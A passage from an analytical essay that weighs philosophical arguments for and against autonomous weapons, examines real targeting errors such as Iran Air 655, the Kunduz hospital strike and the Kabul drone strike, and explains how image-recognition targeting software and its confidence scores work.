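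Finally, a commander, unlike a program, expects to answer for the result of a strike, perhaps to an inquiry or a court, and so has a reason to check the target file again. But fear of blame doesn't always favour restraint, because an officer who decides not to strike an enemy launcher may have to answer for the town it hits an hour later. Autonomous weapons need not remove the fear of blame, since the officer who launches one can expect questions about it, but that fear then affects the decision to launch and no longer affects each shot.

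All four mechanisms require the person making the relevant choice to be morally invested at the moment of choosing. Heller's sleepless recruit may be too exhausted to feel any such investment. In a planned strike, the person whose care matters most may be an analyst who will never learn what happened to the building.

### Killing by routine

Heller and Arkin worry about soldiers who kill out of rage or panic. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, and Neil Renic, an ethicist at the University of New South Wales, worry more about people who kill calmly because an organisation has made killing their job. In their 2023 article *Crimes of Dispassion*, they argue that autonomous weapons would reduce hot-blooded crimes but increase cold-blooded ones.

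Renic and Schwarz argue that systematic killing degrades both its targets and the people who do the killing. It degrades targets by sorting them into broad categories that hide differences between individuals, including differences that would show that someone is innocent. To explain how it degrades the killers, they draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who named three processes that weaken resistance to violence. Authorisation by a superior lets people leave the moral question to that superior. Routinisation divides the work into small tasks, so the question seldom comes up. Dehumanisation makes the victims seem to fall outside morality.

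They argue that autonomous weapons would strengthen all three. Operators who cannot follow a computer's reasoning tend to defer to it, which gives it some of the authority of a superior officer. Different people design the system, set its parameters and supervise it, and each can focus on a technical task. The person under attack becomes a pattern in the data that matches "enemy" with some percentage of confidence.

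Renic and Schwarz cite the American war in Vietnam as one example. Robert McNamara, a former Ford executive who had become secretary of defence, managed the war by statistics, chiefly the count of enemy dead. Troops under pressure to raise the count could treat almost anyone in a conical hat or loose dark clothes as a possible enemy. Another example is the American drone programme, which its defenders first justified as a way to kill confirmed terrorists of the highest rank. Standards slipped as strikes became routine, and Barack Obama later said that "the machinery of it started becoming too easy". Renic and Schwarz also discuss colonial warfare and the Nazi camps, but state that they do not regard autonomous weapons as morally equivalent to genocide.

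They think doubt helps prevent such killing. Even after applying every criterion, staff often cannot be sure that someone is a legitimate target, and this uncertainty gives a person the chance to ask whether the criteria themselves are too broad. A weapon that converts doubt into a probability and fires when it exceeds a threshold removes that chance.

The history is better evidence about organisations than about machines. People did the killing in Vietnam, and their ability to understand what they were doing didn't stop the body count from rewarding careless killing. Renic and Schwarz accept that people constantly fall short, but answer that machines lack even the capacity to do better. Removing people would therefore remove a possible restraint, but their own cases suggest that this restraint often fails in the kind of organisation they describe. Someone on Heller's side could add that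 a machine can't be promoted for padding a body count, though the officers who define its targets might be.

In their 2025 reply to Heller in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, Schwarz and Renic answer his complaint that critics idealise soldiers by saying that he idealises machines. They say that no critic they know of relies on people being good, and that Heller compares an exhausted recruit with a machine that works as advertised. Some of his figures come from advertising, including 94.78 per cent accuracy in recognising objects, from the material of one company, Malong Technologies, and nearly 95 per cent for detecting weapons, from a promotional video for PatScan, a scanner meant for places like shopping malls and hotels.

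Schwarz and Renic prefer systems theorist Stafford Beer's maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does. They would judge autonomous weapons by the targeting systems that armies already run, which press people to approve targets very quickly. This is a fair criticism of Heller's figures, since success in a hotel lobby is weak evidence of success in a village under fire. It shows that a state would have trouble proving its machine good enough, a burden Heller already puts on the state, but it doesn't show that moral investment improves decisions.

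### Who decides when a weapon chooses

Many moral objections to autonomous weapons start from the idea that a machine should not decide who dies. Heller replies that the machine decides nothing, because people determine which kinds of person and object it will attack and the weapon carries out their rules. If so, the officer who sets the rules can have the moral investment that critics want.

Schwarz and Renic agree that machines do not make decisions as people do. They object to a machine taking over a role that used to require human judgement. They point out that Heller accepts that nobody can know in advance every target an autonomous weapon will engage. An officer who sends a drone to destroy rocket launchers in a ten-kilometre square has made a judgement about launchers in general, but not about a particular launcher, such as one on a railway crossing.

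Heller answers that soldiers have long killed without that kind of knowledge, and that remote killing already lacks any face-to-face understanding of the victim. His examples include CAPTOR, an American sea mine that waited on the seabed and released a homing torpedo when it detected a submarine, and reconnaissance by fire, in which troops shoot into a possible enemy hiding place to see whether anyone reacts, without knowing who, if anyone, is there.

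Schwarz and Renic argue that the new weapons differ from CAPTOR because they would identify targets by much broader criteria and with much more autonomy. They add that troops who fire into a treeline may not know who is there, but they know what it means to kill someone. Skerker and colleagues make a similar point about a missile officer on a submarine. He never sees the people he kills, but he can think about what their lives are worth to them, partly because he knows an enemy missile could kill him and his fellow citizens.

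This answer shows that a person can still understand what killing means from a distance, but it applies equally to the officer who launches an autonomous weapon, since she also knows that people she will never see may die. If something is missing in her case, it must be a judgement about the particular target at the time of the attack. The missile officer normally has a specified target, so his case doesn't help Heller here. Reconnaissance by fire does help, because critics who demand a judgement about each target have to condemn that practice too, though some of them might be willing to.

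### Acting for the right reasons

A soldier might hate an ethnic group and enlist to kill its members. Even if his country's war is just and he shoots only lawful targets, the same people a decent soldier would have shot, many people would say that he acts wrongly and that an army should not knowingly send him.

The other objection from Purves and colleagues, which builds on cases like this one, is that killing well in war requires acting for the right reasons as well as choosing the right targets. The just war tradition gives them some support, since Augustine and Aquinas cared about the state of both the soldier's will and the ruler's.

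The argument continues that machines fail this requirement because they do not act for reasons. On the usual philosophical accounts, acting for a reason involves beliefs and desires, or at least taking some fact to count in favour of what one does. These states probably require consciousness. A drone may save the town by destroying the launcher, but that is not its reason for attacking. In this respect it resembles a sociopath who feels nothing about killing and obeys every order. Armies cannot screen out every sociopath, but recruiting them in large numbers as a policy would be morally different, and on this argument a state that fields autonomous weapons has adopted a similar policy.

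Two of the philosophers behind this argument later pointed out, with Skerker, that it "cuts both ways". A machine that lacks good reasons for killing also lacks hatred. If most soldiers killed from evil motives, a concern about motives would favour replacing them with machines. The argument therefore seems to depend on why soldiers usually fire, unless killing for no reason is as bad as killing for an evil one.

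Landmines raise another difficulty. The objection does not apply to an ordinary mine, which kills whoever steps on it, but it would apply to a mine that could distinguish soldiers from children, because that mine would select its targets. Purves and colleagues accept this consequence, while also accepting that the second mine would be morally better in sparing civilians. On their view, the lack of right reasons always counts against an autonomous weapon, but other considerations can outweigh it, for instance if the weapon made significantly fewer mistakes than soldiers.

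Heller's reply that people set the rules also applies here. A rifle has no reasons for what it does, but people don't object to that because the soldier who fires it has reasons. Similarly, the officer who sends the drone may sincerely want to protect the town. Anyone who rejects this reply has to argue that the drone separates her reasons from the death in a way that a rifle doesn't.

### What soldiers owe their enemies

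Skerker and colleagues try to supply that missing step by asking why soldiers may kill each other at all.

The argument for a "martial contract" starts with the police. An officer who makes a lawful arrest does not wrong the person she detains. People owe it to their neighbours to support just institutions, which includes giving up certain claims against officials who follow the rules. This duty crosses borders, which is why a tourist has to obey a foreign police officer. In war, each side's soldiers owe something to the people the other army protects. So they give up their claim against attack by enemy soldiers who respect the rules of war, and in return they gain permission to attack those soldiers. Nobody signs this contract, but the argument treats volunteers as accepting it when they enlist. It leaves aside the harder case of conscripts.

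A person can give this permission only to someone able to bear the duties that come with it, and good behaviour is not enough to show that ability. A boy who refrains from hitting his brother because he fears punishment is obedient but not yet morally mature. A duty-bearer has to understand that moral rules are different in kind from rules for matching shirts and ties. That requires some grasp of what a life is worth to the person living it, which people get from having their own plans and knowing that they will die. Skerker and colleagues doubt that a machine could feel anything, and they conclude that even one that followed the laws of war perfectly could not hold the permission.

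An officer also cannot pass her own permission to kill on to an autonomous weapon. Similarly, a client who lets an accountant see her finances has not agreed to let him send the papers to another firm. An officer who uses an autonomous weapon against an enemy soldier therefore wrongs him, even though he is a lawful target and another weapon would have killed him just as painfully.

This version of the argument avoids the problem of soldiers' motives because it requires only that soldiers be able to act for moral reasons, not that they use that ability well. A soldier with ugly motives can therefore still hold the permission to kill. A trained dog, a child or a sociopath lacks the ability and so cannot hold the permission, and an army that sent them to kill would wrong its enemies in the same way.

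Many philosophers reject the starting point that soldiers who fight for an unjust cause have the same right to kill as those who resist them. Skerker and colleagues know this and say that they mainly want to explain a widespread aversion and do not hope to persuade sceptics. They disclose that one of the three does not feel that death by robot is worse than death by terrorist.

The account also needs a sharp line between using a weapon and handing over the attack. Skerker and colleagues grant that an unsophisticated weapon is only a tool, so the soldier who uses it does the killing. A sophisticated one, they say, picks out people on its own without being a moral agent, so the officer does not count as having targeted them. Heller would say that she did target them, through the rules she set. If he is right, the enemy gave the permission to her and she is using it. On Skerker and colleagues'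 account, a weapon whose sensors keep improving must at some point stop being a tool and become a subcontractor, but they do not say where that happens.

It is also unclear what soldiers would agree to. In this model, they accept the rules of war partly because the rules protect them. If a machine were much better than frightened recruits at noticing surrender, a soldier might sensibly agree to let enemy officers use it. Skerker and colleagues accept that such a machine would give him greater assurance against unjust killing, but insist that it would still have no authority to kill him. Their position is consistent, but it makes the contract look less like something soldiers would choose for their own good.

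### The freedom not to fire

Yuval Shany and Shereshevsky are Israeli professors of international law, and Shany is a former member of the UN Human Rights Committee. In *Programmed to Obey* (2025), they assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons obey the law at least as well as soldiers do, but they still object to the weapons because of something in the structure of the law.

The law of war treats violence as a regrettable compromise. It permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but never requires them to, or to use all the force it allows. A weapon programmed to attack whatever the law allows would in effect turn these permissions into orders. Shany and Shereshevsky fear that armies would then use all permissible force against all legitimate targets, all the time. Heller's remark that compassion is not a legal requirement doesn't weaken this argument, because a weapon that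 only follows the law would then have no reason to spare lawful targets.

One argument for leaving the final decision to a human rests on the value of choice, including a choice made on a whim. It does not rest on compassion, because emotions also lead soldiers to murder. A soldier who can refuse remains partly the author of his own life, and the person he is targeting can hope to be spared. On this view, the soldier's choice and the target's hope are both part of human dignity, and both disappear once an autonomous weapon makes the final decision.

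Choice has the same problem as compassion, however. A soldier who is free to depart from instructions to spare someone can use the same freedom to kill a prisoner. If the freedom is valuable in itself, it is valuable in both cases, and a defender has to explain why the prisoner should suffer for it.

Whether a weapon uses all the force the law allows also depends on its design. A weapon with Arkin's ethical governor would not fire on legal permission alone. Commanders could set such a weapon to ignore soldiers who are bathing or asleep. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that their argument from the law would weaken if engineers built weapons that held back as people do, although that restraint would itself be scripted. They see few signs that states plan to build such weapons.

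They do not extend the objection to decision-support systems. A commander can still refuse a recommended target, and they count this formal ability as enough even if automation bias makes refusal unlikely. The exemption follows from their premises, but it shows how little their argument requires. A commander who approved the warehouse strike without opening the file would have had the freedom they want to protect, but the people inside would have gained nothing from it.

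### If machines did kill fewer civilians

Suppose careful trials established that one machine killed fewer civilians than soldiers did in one setting, such as the village street. We could no longer argue that soldiers would be safer for those civilians because people check harder, notice unforeseen facts or fear an inquiry, because the soldiers in the trials could do all of that and still killed more civilians.

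Even if a trial showed that automated weapons killed fewer civilians than people did, mercy towards enemy soldiers would still be some reason to prefer people, because a count of dead civilians leaves those soldiers out. Much of the worry about systematic killing would also remain. A trial can measure errors per attack, but only evidence about whole wars could show whether an army with such weapons would widen its target categories over ten years.

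The objections based on right reasons, the martial contract and the freedom not to fire don't depend on how many people die, so they would still apply if automation reduced deaths. But most of the scholars who raise them don't treat them as decisive. Purves and colleagues accept that a large enough gain could outweigh the wrong. Shany and Shereshevsky say the same of weapons that dramatically outperform people and considerably reduce suffering, but want states to make a strong case first. Skerker and colleagues decline to say whether duty or outcome should take priority.

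Schwarz and Renic go further, presenting the gap between people and machines as making autonomous weapons "intrinsically evil as instruments of killing". Heller's most general complaint about deontological objections, that they would forbid these weapons even if the weapons reduced civilian deaths, applies to this position. Schwarz and Renic reply that he assumes the harms and benefits are straightforward to measure. That is a good reason to doubt a claimed proof that the weapons reduce civilian deaths, but it doesn't settle what to do if the proof is sound.

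Those who think better outcomes can outweigh the wrong of using a machine must say how large the gain has to be, and none of them gives a figure. A commander who accepted the martial contract might send soldiers if the machine would save only one civilian in a year of fighting, but send the machine if it would save a thousand. A woman living on the village street could fairly ask why she should run any extra risk so that the enemy soldiers near her home are killed by someone who understands what killing is. Skerker and colleagues would answer that she, too, accepts danger only from people who can grasp what her life is worth. That may explain why the machine would wrong her, but it gives her little reason to prefer the greater chance of dying.

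## How human targeting decisions go wrong

Inquiries into real attacks are better evidence than the invented cases of the sleepless recruit who fires on children and the analyst who pictures a family asleep in the warehouse. In a real case, investigators can compare what a crew believed with what its tapes and radio logs recorded. In each of the three attacks below, American forces killed civilians they had mistaken for an enemy. The forces had a few minutes to decide in the first case, over an hour in the second and most of a day in the third.

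### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. Seven minutes later the ship hit the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988) reconstructed those minutes from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

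The crew had some reason to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence had warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend. The plane was flying towards the ship and did not answer radio warnings, probably because the pilot was busy with air traffic control and wasn't monitoring the distress frequency.

Key people in the ship's combat information centre came to believe that an F-14 was diving at them, but the ship's Aegis system, which tracks aircraft by radar and displays the results to operators, showed the aircraft climbing. Aegis recorded the plane at 2,500 feet when it was 44 nautical miles away, 7,000 feet at 29 miles, 9,200 feet at 22 miles and 11,000 feet at 15 miles. It was at 12,950 feet when the ship launched its first missile, and it had not descended at any point. The crew's radio warnings to the plane also gave rising altitudes of 4,000,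 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000 feet.

The mistake about the type of aircraft probably began with the device that read transponder codes, which did not automatically follow a selected plane. The identification supervisor selected the airliner on his screen as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, while the device kept reading codes near the airfield. It picked up a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, possibly from an aircraft parked on the ground. The supervisor announced a possible F-14, and another operator put that label on the large screen. The main system received only the airliner's own code throughout.

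Later, when the plane was about 15 miles away, a petty officer who kept the others informed about aircraft began wrongly calling out that it was losing height. The large screens could not show altitude in real time, so checking it meant looking at a small readout on a console. The captain's air-defence adviser had one directly in front of him, but he passed the report on without looking. He told the inquiry that data meant nothing to him at that moment because he was reacting to people he knew to be reliable.

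Fogarty estimated that Captain Will Rogers learned of the possible threat about 3 minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought Rogers really had less than a minute. Rogers was also directing the fight against the gunboats. One of his guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so hard at 30 knots that books and equipment fell off the desks.

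Stress seems to have changed what some of the crew saw or remembered. One operator recalled the plane at 12,000 feet when it was 25 miles away and at 7,800 feet when it was 10 miles away. According to the tapes, it was at 8,400 feet and then 12,950 feet. Another man also remembered 7,800 feet, and Fogarty found that the plane passed through that height 33 seconds after the missile hit it. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is sure of what is happening unconsciously makes the evidence fit. Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation, that the petty officer may have read out the plane's distance, which was falling, and others may have taken it for altitude.

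Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. Crist thought it might have been pivotal, and Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the ship's system alone. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the report was unlikely to have been decisive, because an unidentified aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked and Rogers had no time to rule that out. But Rogers had already held fire at 20 miles, against his adviser's recommendation, because his crew had detected no fighter radar. This suggests that contrary evidence could still have changed his mind.

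The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same plane, and its captain judged that the plane was no threat. Two of his crew recalled identifying it as a flight for the hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca. His decision was easier because his ship was not in a gunfight and the plane was not flying straight at it. Still, the evidence was good enough for a calmer crew to judge the plane correctly. The decisive failure on the Vincennes was probably a reasoning limit, made much worse by lack of time. The crew also faced an epistemic limit, because nobody could see the plane and no transponder code could prove that it was civilian.

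The crew's mistake then became the official account. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Crowe had first said the plane was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its air corridor. Fogarty found that it was flying slower, climbing and inside the corridor. Without the tapes, the false report of a descent might have stayed on the record.

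### The hospital in Kunduz

In September 2015 the Taliban seized the Afghan city of Kunduz, and American and Afghan special forces fought their way back in. Early on 3 October an American AC-130U gunship, an aircraft that circles its target while firing, attacked a trauma hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières, known in the United States as Doctors Without Borders. Hickman (2016), in *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres*, counted 30 dead and 37 wounded. Doctors Without Borders (2016) put the dead at 42, including 14 of its staff.

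The American military had information that could have prevented the attack before the aircraft took off. The hospital had been on its no-strike list for almost a year, and the charity had sent the hospital's coordinates to several headquarters during the fighting. But the crew had launched 69 minutes early to help troops under fire, so they missed the usual briefing and had no current documents. One of the aircraft's communications systems failed on the way. Over Kunduz, the crew moved to avoid a threat from the ground, which made their sensors less accurate.

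The gunship was there to support the American ground force, whose Afghan partners were planning a raid on a government compound that the Taliban were thought to hold. The ground commander's air controller, who directs aircraft by radio, sent the crew the compound's coordinates, but their sensors showed the middle of a field at that location. The crew looked for a more plausible target and settled on a large complex about 300 metres away, which was the hospital. They asked whether this was the target, and 15 seconds later the controller said yes. He had checked with his commander, who had asked the Afghans, but none of the Americans on the ground could see the building the crew was looking at.

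Once the aircraft was directly over the city and its sensors were more accurate, a crew member entered the coordinates again and saw a different complex, which he thought looked like a county prison. This was the real target, about 400 metres from the hospital. The crew asked for a description, and the controller mentioned an outer wall, several buildings and an arched gate on the north side. The description was vague enough to fit the hospital they had been watching, so they went back to it.

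The gunship's crew had time to check the target, since they watched the hospital for 68 minutes before firing. One of them complained that the controller was being "very vague". They asked several sensible questions, but of people who could not see the target. They sent its coordinates to a higher headquarters only seconds before opening fire. The gunship fired 211 rounds over half an hour. The charity's staff began contacting the military 11 minutes into the attack, and the commands took almost 20 minutes to work out what the aircraft was hitting.

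Heller, following the legal scholar Peter Margulies, treats the arch as an example of confirmation bias, since arches are common in the region and proved nothing. This fairly explains why the crew rejected the correct compound. But the crew also didn't know that the building was a hospital, although their own military did. The wider organisation created this epistemic limit by failing to get the list to them.

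The attack would not have been legitimate even if the gunship had identified and hit the intended compound. The controller declared nine people in the complex hostile only because the Taliban were thought to control it, which violated the command's guidance. The ground commander also had no authority to order offensive fire of this kind.

### The car in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and many Afghans at Kabul airport, an American drone destroyed a white Toyota Corolla in a residential courtyard in the city. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for a nutrition charity based in California.

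The military had intelligence that the local branch of Islamic State would use a white Corolla in another attack, and it was watching a place it linked to the group. When Ahmadi's car appeared nearby, drone operators followed it for about eight hours. They knew where he drove and whom he met. They believed they were watching someone prepare a bombing, and they thought they had little time to act once he parked.

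Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, led the inquiry and attributed the mistake partly to confirmation bias and poor communication. Heller lists evidence that the operators discounted, including the charity's presence at one location and people moving about unexpectedly in the compound. Said also found that the video showed a child about two minutes before the strike, though a viewer would have had to be looking for one to notice. He found no violation of the law of war.

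The misleading intelligence was an epistemic limit, but a reasoning limit probably decided the result. People who expected a bombing mistook ordinary errands for preparations, and watching for eight hours gave them more errands to misread. Heller cites a hypothetical that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published in 2005. A commander learns that three enemy officials are in a white Jeep with a black roof and destroys a matching Jeep full of civilians, without asking how many cars in the area fit that description. The same question applied in Kabul, where white Corollas are extremely common.

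### What experiments add

Inquiries start from a disaster, which makes it easy to find bias in hindsight. Nobody would have investigated a misreading that ended well. Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher knows the right answer in advance and can change one condition at a time.

Leonard Adelman and Terry Bresnick tested operators of the Patriot, the US Army's air-defence missile, on a task similar to the one the Vincennes crew got wrong. Aircraft appeared on a screen one at a time and behaved in ways that suggested either friend or foe. Some clues were misleading, and the researchers varied when they appeared. According to Heller, operators made more mistakes when the misleading clue came early, because they gave too much weight to their first impression. If changing the order of the same clues can change the decision to fire, that decision depends partly on chance. Because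 the subjects were trained operators doing their own job, this is the most relevant of the experiments to air defence.

Kevin Fleming, Carole Bandy and Matthew Kimble showed American military cadets the face of a white, Black or Middle Eastern man, then briefly showed them a man in civilian clothes holding either a gun or an ordinary object such as a drill. The cadets had to decide quickly whether to shoot. They mistook tools for guns more often after seeing a Middle Eastern man in traditional dress.

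Earlier work by Joshua Correll and colleagues suggests how such errors arise. Their subjects could tell guns from other objects equally well whether the man holding them was Black or white, but needed less certainty before shooting a Black man. A clearer picture would not necessarily correct this error, because the fault is in the threshold for firing. Heller describes Correll's subjects as police officers, but the 2002 article he cites tested students and members of the public. The same team later tested police in Denver and found much less racial bias in their decisions to shoot. Training may therefore reduce the bias seen in untrained people.

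Jessica Witt and James Brockmole asked students to say quickly whether a man in a picture was holding a gun or something harmless. The students were more likely to report a gun if they were holding one themselves than if they were holding a ball. A gun lying nearby had no such effect. The finding is more relevant to a soldier on patrol than to a commander reading the warehouse file, who isn't holding a weapon. Witt and Brockmole thought that merely planning to use a gun might have a similar effect, which would make the finding more relevant to an operations room, but that goes further beyond what they tested.

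In a Norwegian study by Rolf Larsen, 59 per cent of severely sleep-deprived cadets were willing to follow an order to shoot at people they could not positively identify as combatants. Heller gives no comparable figure for rested cadets, so it is hard to know how much of the result comes from exhaustion and how much from the habit of obeying orders.

Other studies better isolate the effect of mental fatigue. In one, Heller reports, 49 minutes of demanding mental work made soldiers 16 per cent more likely to wrongly shoot at a target. In a follow-up, the tiring task also required soldiers to hold back a response, as they must when deciding not to fire. The increase was 33 per cent, even though almost all of them were good shots. Harris Lieberman and colleagues found that severe stress and lack of sleep impaired even experienced Army Rangers and Navy SEALs.

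The experiments are strong evidence that order, expectation and fatigue affect decisions to shoot, but much weaker evidence of how often this happens in war. Heller gives the direction of the effects for the Patriot operators, Fleming's cadets and the students holding guns, but not their size. Even a large relative increase can mean few additional mistakes if the starting rate is low. For example, a 33 per cent rise would add 1 wrongful shot per 100 if the starting rate were 3 in 100, but 10 if it were 30 in 100.

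### How many deaths come from misidentification

Larry Lewis, an analyst at the American research organisation CNA who has studied civilian casualties for the US military, distinguishes two main ways attackers harm civilians by accident. They may mistake civilians for combatants, as in Kunduz and Kabul, or identify the target correctly but not realise that civilians are near it. The warehouse case would have been an accident of the second kind if the brigade really had stored rockets there and a family had been sleeping in the office.

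Heller has cited two estimates for misidentification, nearly half and 70 per cent, which are not directly comparable because the lower one includes the wounded and the higher one adds the war in Iraq. Counting incidents instead of casualties could give a different figure, because a single mistake by a gunship can kill more people than dozens of mistakes at checkpoints. Sources also differ on whether 30 or 42 people died at Kunduz.

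Both figures also depend on someone recognising the mistake. If a crew kills a farmer and reports a dead insurgent, and nobody on the ground contradicts the report, the farmer isn't counted as a civilian death. Collateral deaths can also go unrecorded, for instance when nobody searches the rubble, so the published shares could be too high or too low. The figures still support the weaker conclusion that misidentification is a major cause of civilian deaths, and therefore that a tool that reliably reduced it could save many lives.

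Neither share is an error rate, because neither includes correct decisions. Fogarty recorded at least 1,775 commercial flights passing through one air traffic control centre in the Gulf in the week ending 13 July 1988. Most never came near a warship, but their number suggests that an inquiry into one disaster leaves out many correct decisions.

### When experience helps and when it doesn't

A defender of human judgement can reasonably say that commanders, unlike students and tired cadets, have years of experience and a staff to catch mistakes.

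The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein started from opposite views of experience. Kahneman had studied errors of judgement, while Klein had studied people, such as fire commanders, who decide well under pressure. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust when the setting contains regular patterns and the expert has learned them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the intuition is right.

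Some military work meets these conditions. A Patriot operator can practise on hundreds of simulated tracks in a week and learn at once which ones were hostile, though the order of the clues misled even trained operators. Approving strikes on buildings meets the conditions much less well, because enemies change their methods and the commander may never learn who was inside. After Kunduz, General John Campbell, the American commander in Afghanistan, approved a recommendation that his headquarters review every strike on a building and share the lessons. This suggests commanders had not been getting such feedback routinely.

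The first feedback on the Kabul strike was false, because the Pentagon initially said the strike had stopped a car bomb. It admitted the mistake more than two weeks later, after journalists had investigated. Without an investigation, the operators could have become more confident in the judgement that had misled them.

Training can supply some of the missing practice. Fogarty recommended that naval exercises include drones flying like airliners near simulated hostile targets, so that crews would practise holding fire as well as shooting. This would help with patterns that trainers foresee, but less with an enemy who deliberately behaves like a civilian, because behaviour would then be an unreliable guide to who is hostile.

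A staff is a safeguard only if its members check different evidence. On the Vincennes, three other watchstanders supported the report of a descent, though Crowe doubted they had reached that view independently. In Kunduz, the ground commander's confirmation reassured the crew, but he was relying on Afghan partners who were describing another building. More people handle the warehouse file and the process takes longer, so there are more chances to check it properly, but an early mistake can survive every review if each reviewer starts from the same summary.

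The evidence suggests that planned strikes go wrong more because of bad information and reviewers who rely on one another than because of panic. Nobody seems to have run a good experiment on experienced commanders with full staffs and realistic target files.

### What automation could have prevented

Kunduz is the clearest case for automation. A simple program on the aircraft, without artificial intelligence, could have checked where the guns were pointing against the no-strike list and warned the crew that the target was a hospital. It would have needed a current copy of the list on board, since the crew had missed their briefing and then lost a communications link. It would also have had to check the building in the gunsight, not only the coordinates the controller sent, which were for the Afghan compound.

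The program would not have corrected the ground commander's misuse of his authority. It might have moved the attack to the compound he intended, where the crew would still have had no legal basis for firing.

On the Vincennes, better automation could probably have corrected the false report that the plane was descending. Crowe suggested showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen, and Fogarty recommended looking into equipment that would keep the transponder reader on the selected aircraft. With both changes, the crew might never have labelled the plane an F-14, and Rogers could have seen for himself that it was climbing. Whether he would then have held fire depends on whether Fogarty or Crowe was right about the importance of altitude.

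An autonomous Aegis might still have shot down the airliner. The system measured the plane's altitude correctly but could not identify the type of aircraft. If programmers had told it to fire on any unidentified aircraft that approached from Iran and ignored warnings, it could have fired on Flight 655 even while correctly recording that the airliner was climbing. The Vincennes case supports Bo's point about mixed causes, because the operators misread the evidence, but the equipment made one mistake easy to make and the other hard to notice.

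The Kabul error is the hardest to fix. Software could have matched one of the car's stops to the charity's address, warned that white Corollas were common, or spotted the child in the video. Any of these might have made someone hesitate, though two minutes is little time to stop a strike that everyone already believes is urgent. But the same intelligence could also have led a program to flag Ahmadi's car, and the program might not have been instructed to check whether he was simply at work.

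## Whether machines identify targets more reliably than people

How often a program would flag an innocent car like Ahmadi's depends partly on how well it recognises what a camera shows and partly on how many innocent cars look like its target. People arguing about accuracy often leave out the number of similar cars, which can be high enough to make most of an accurate program's alarms false.

### From an image to a label

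Suppose a drone photographs the rocket launcher near the village. The software receives the photograph as a grid of numbers that record the colour and brightness of each point, and passes them through a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations. Engineers train the network on many thousands of pictures that people have labelled "launcher", "tanker" or "bus". After each wrong answer, the training procedure adjusts the calculations slightly so that the right label would score higher. In a trained network, the early calculations usually respond to simple features such as edges, and the later ones to combinations of features, such as a row of tubes above a set of wheels.

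The network produces a raw score for every category on its list. To turn the scores into percentages, the software typically raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. If the raw scores are 2 for a launcher, 1 for a water tanker and 0 for a bus, the percentages are about 67, 24 and 9. The operator sees a box around the vehicle with the words "launcher, 67%".

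Somebody also has to choose the threshold above which the software raises an alarm. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more launchers.

The software's percentage is easy to misread. The figures must add up to 100 across the listed categories, so a combine harvester will be classed as a launcher, a tanker or a bus if those are the only choices. The number also reflects how the picture compares with the training pictures. It matches the real chance of being right only if engineers have checked past scores against what the objects turned out to be. War on the Rocks' *59 Percent Likely Hostile* interprets such an output to mean that the software would deem a group hostile 59 times out of 100, but the software could do so even if the group were not hostile.

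A targeting program can be far less accurate than its reported confidence suggests. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force program was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions while reporting 90 per cent confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data, according to Air Force Times. A commander who saw only the confidence figure would not have known that the program was usually wrong.

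### Why accuracy falls outside the test

A network learns whichever features distinguish the categories in its training pictures, and these may not be the features its makers intended. If every launcher in those pictures stood on desert sand, sand may raise the network's estimate that a picture contains a launcher, and the network may miss a launcher in a snowy wood.

When American staff began using Maven to help Ukraine in February 2022, the software was not adapted to snow or tanks, according to *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), a podcast interview with Katrina Manson, the Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project. The staff collected more satellite images, pressed Microsoft and Amazon for better algorithms and retrained the software overnight. It then began to find vehicles in the long column heading for Kyiv. This supports Heller's view that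 machines improve faster than people, since nobody can retrain a thousand soldiers overnight. But the staff first had to notice the problem, and they needed new images of the right kind.

Bad weather and distance remove detail from images, so a truck may be a grey smudge a few pixels wide. Camouflage netting breaks up the outline that the network has learned. Deception is worse because the enemy can adapt to the software. An inflatable launcher with the right tubes and wheels should score well as a target, while a real one under a farm trailer's canopy may score badly. Accuracy measured in spring may therefore be out of date by autumn. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis* (Ish, Ettinger and Ferris, 2021) recommends that evaluation continue as part of regular maintenance after a system enters service, because the world around it keeps changing.

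People are harder for software to interpret than vehicles are. Schwarz and Renic cite research on recognising human actions, which is difficult because the same action looks different from one person or camera angle to another, while different actions can look alike. Violence is especially hard to recognise, partly because researchers have too few recordings of it to train software on. This weakens Heller's point that the law of targeting depends largely on visible facts. Surrender is visible, but a machine has to distinguish raised hands from the many other things people do with their arms. Schwarz and Renic accept that more data and better hardware will probably solve some of these problems, though perhaps not all.

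### Rare targets and false alarms

Suppose there are 1,000 vehicles in and around the village, of which 20 belong to the enemy brigade. A recognition system correctly classifies 95 per cent of military vehicles and 95 per cent of civilian ones. It flags 19 of the 20 military vehicles, but also 49 of the 980 civilian vehicles (5 per cent). Only 19 of its 68 alarms, or 28 per cent, are correct.

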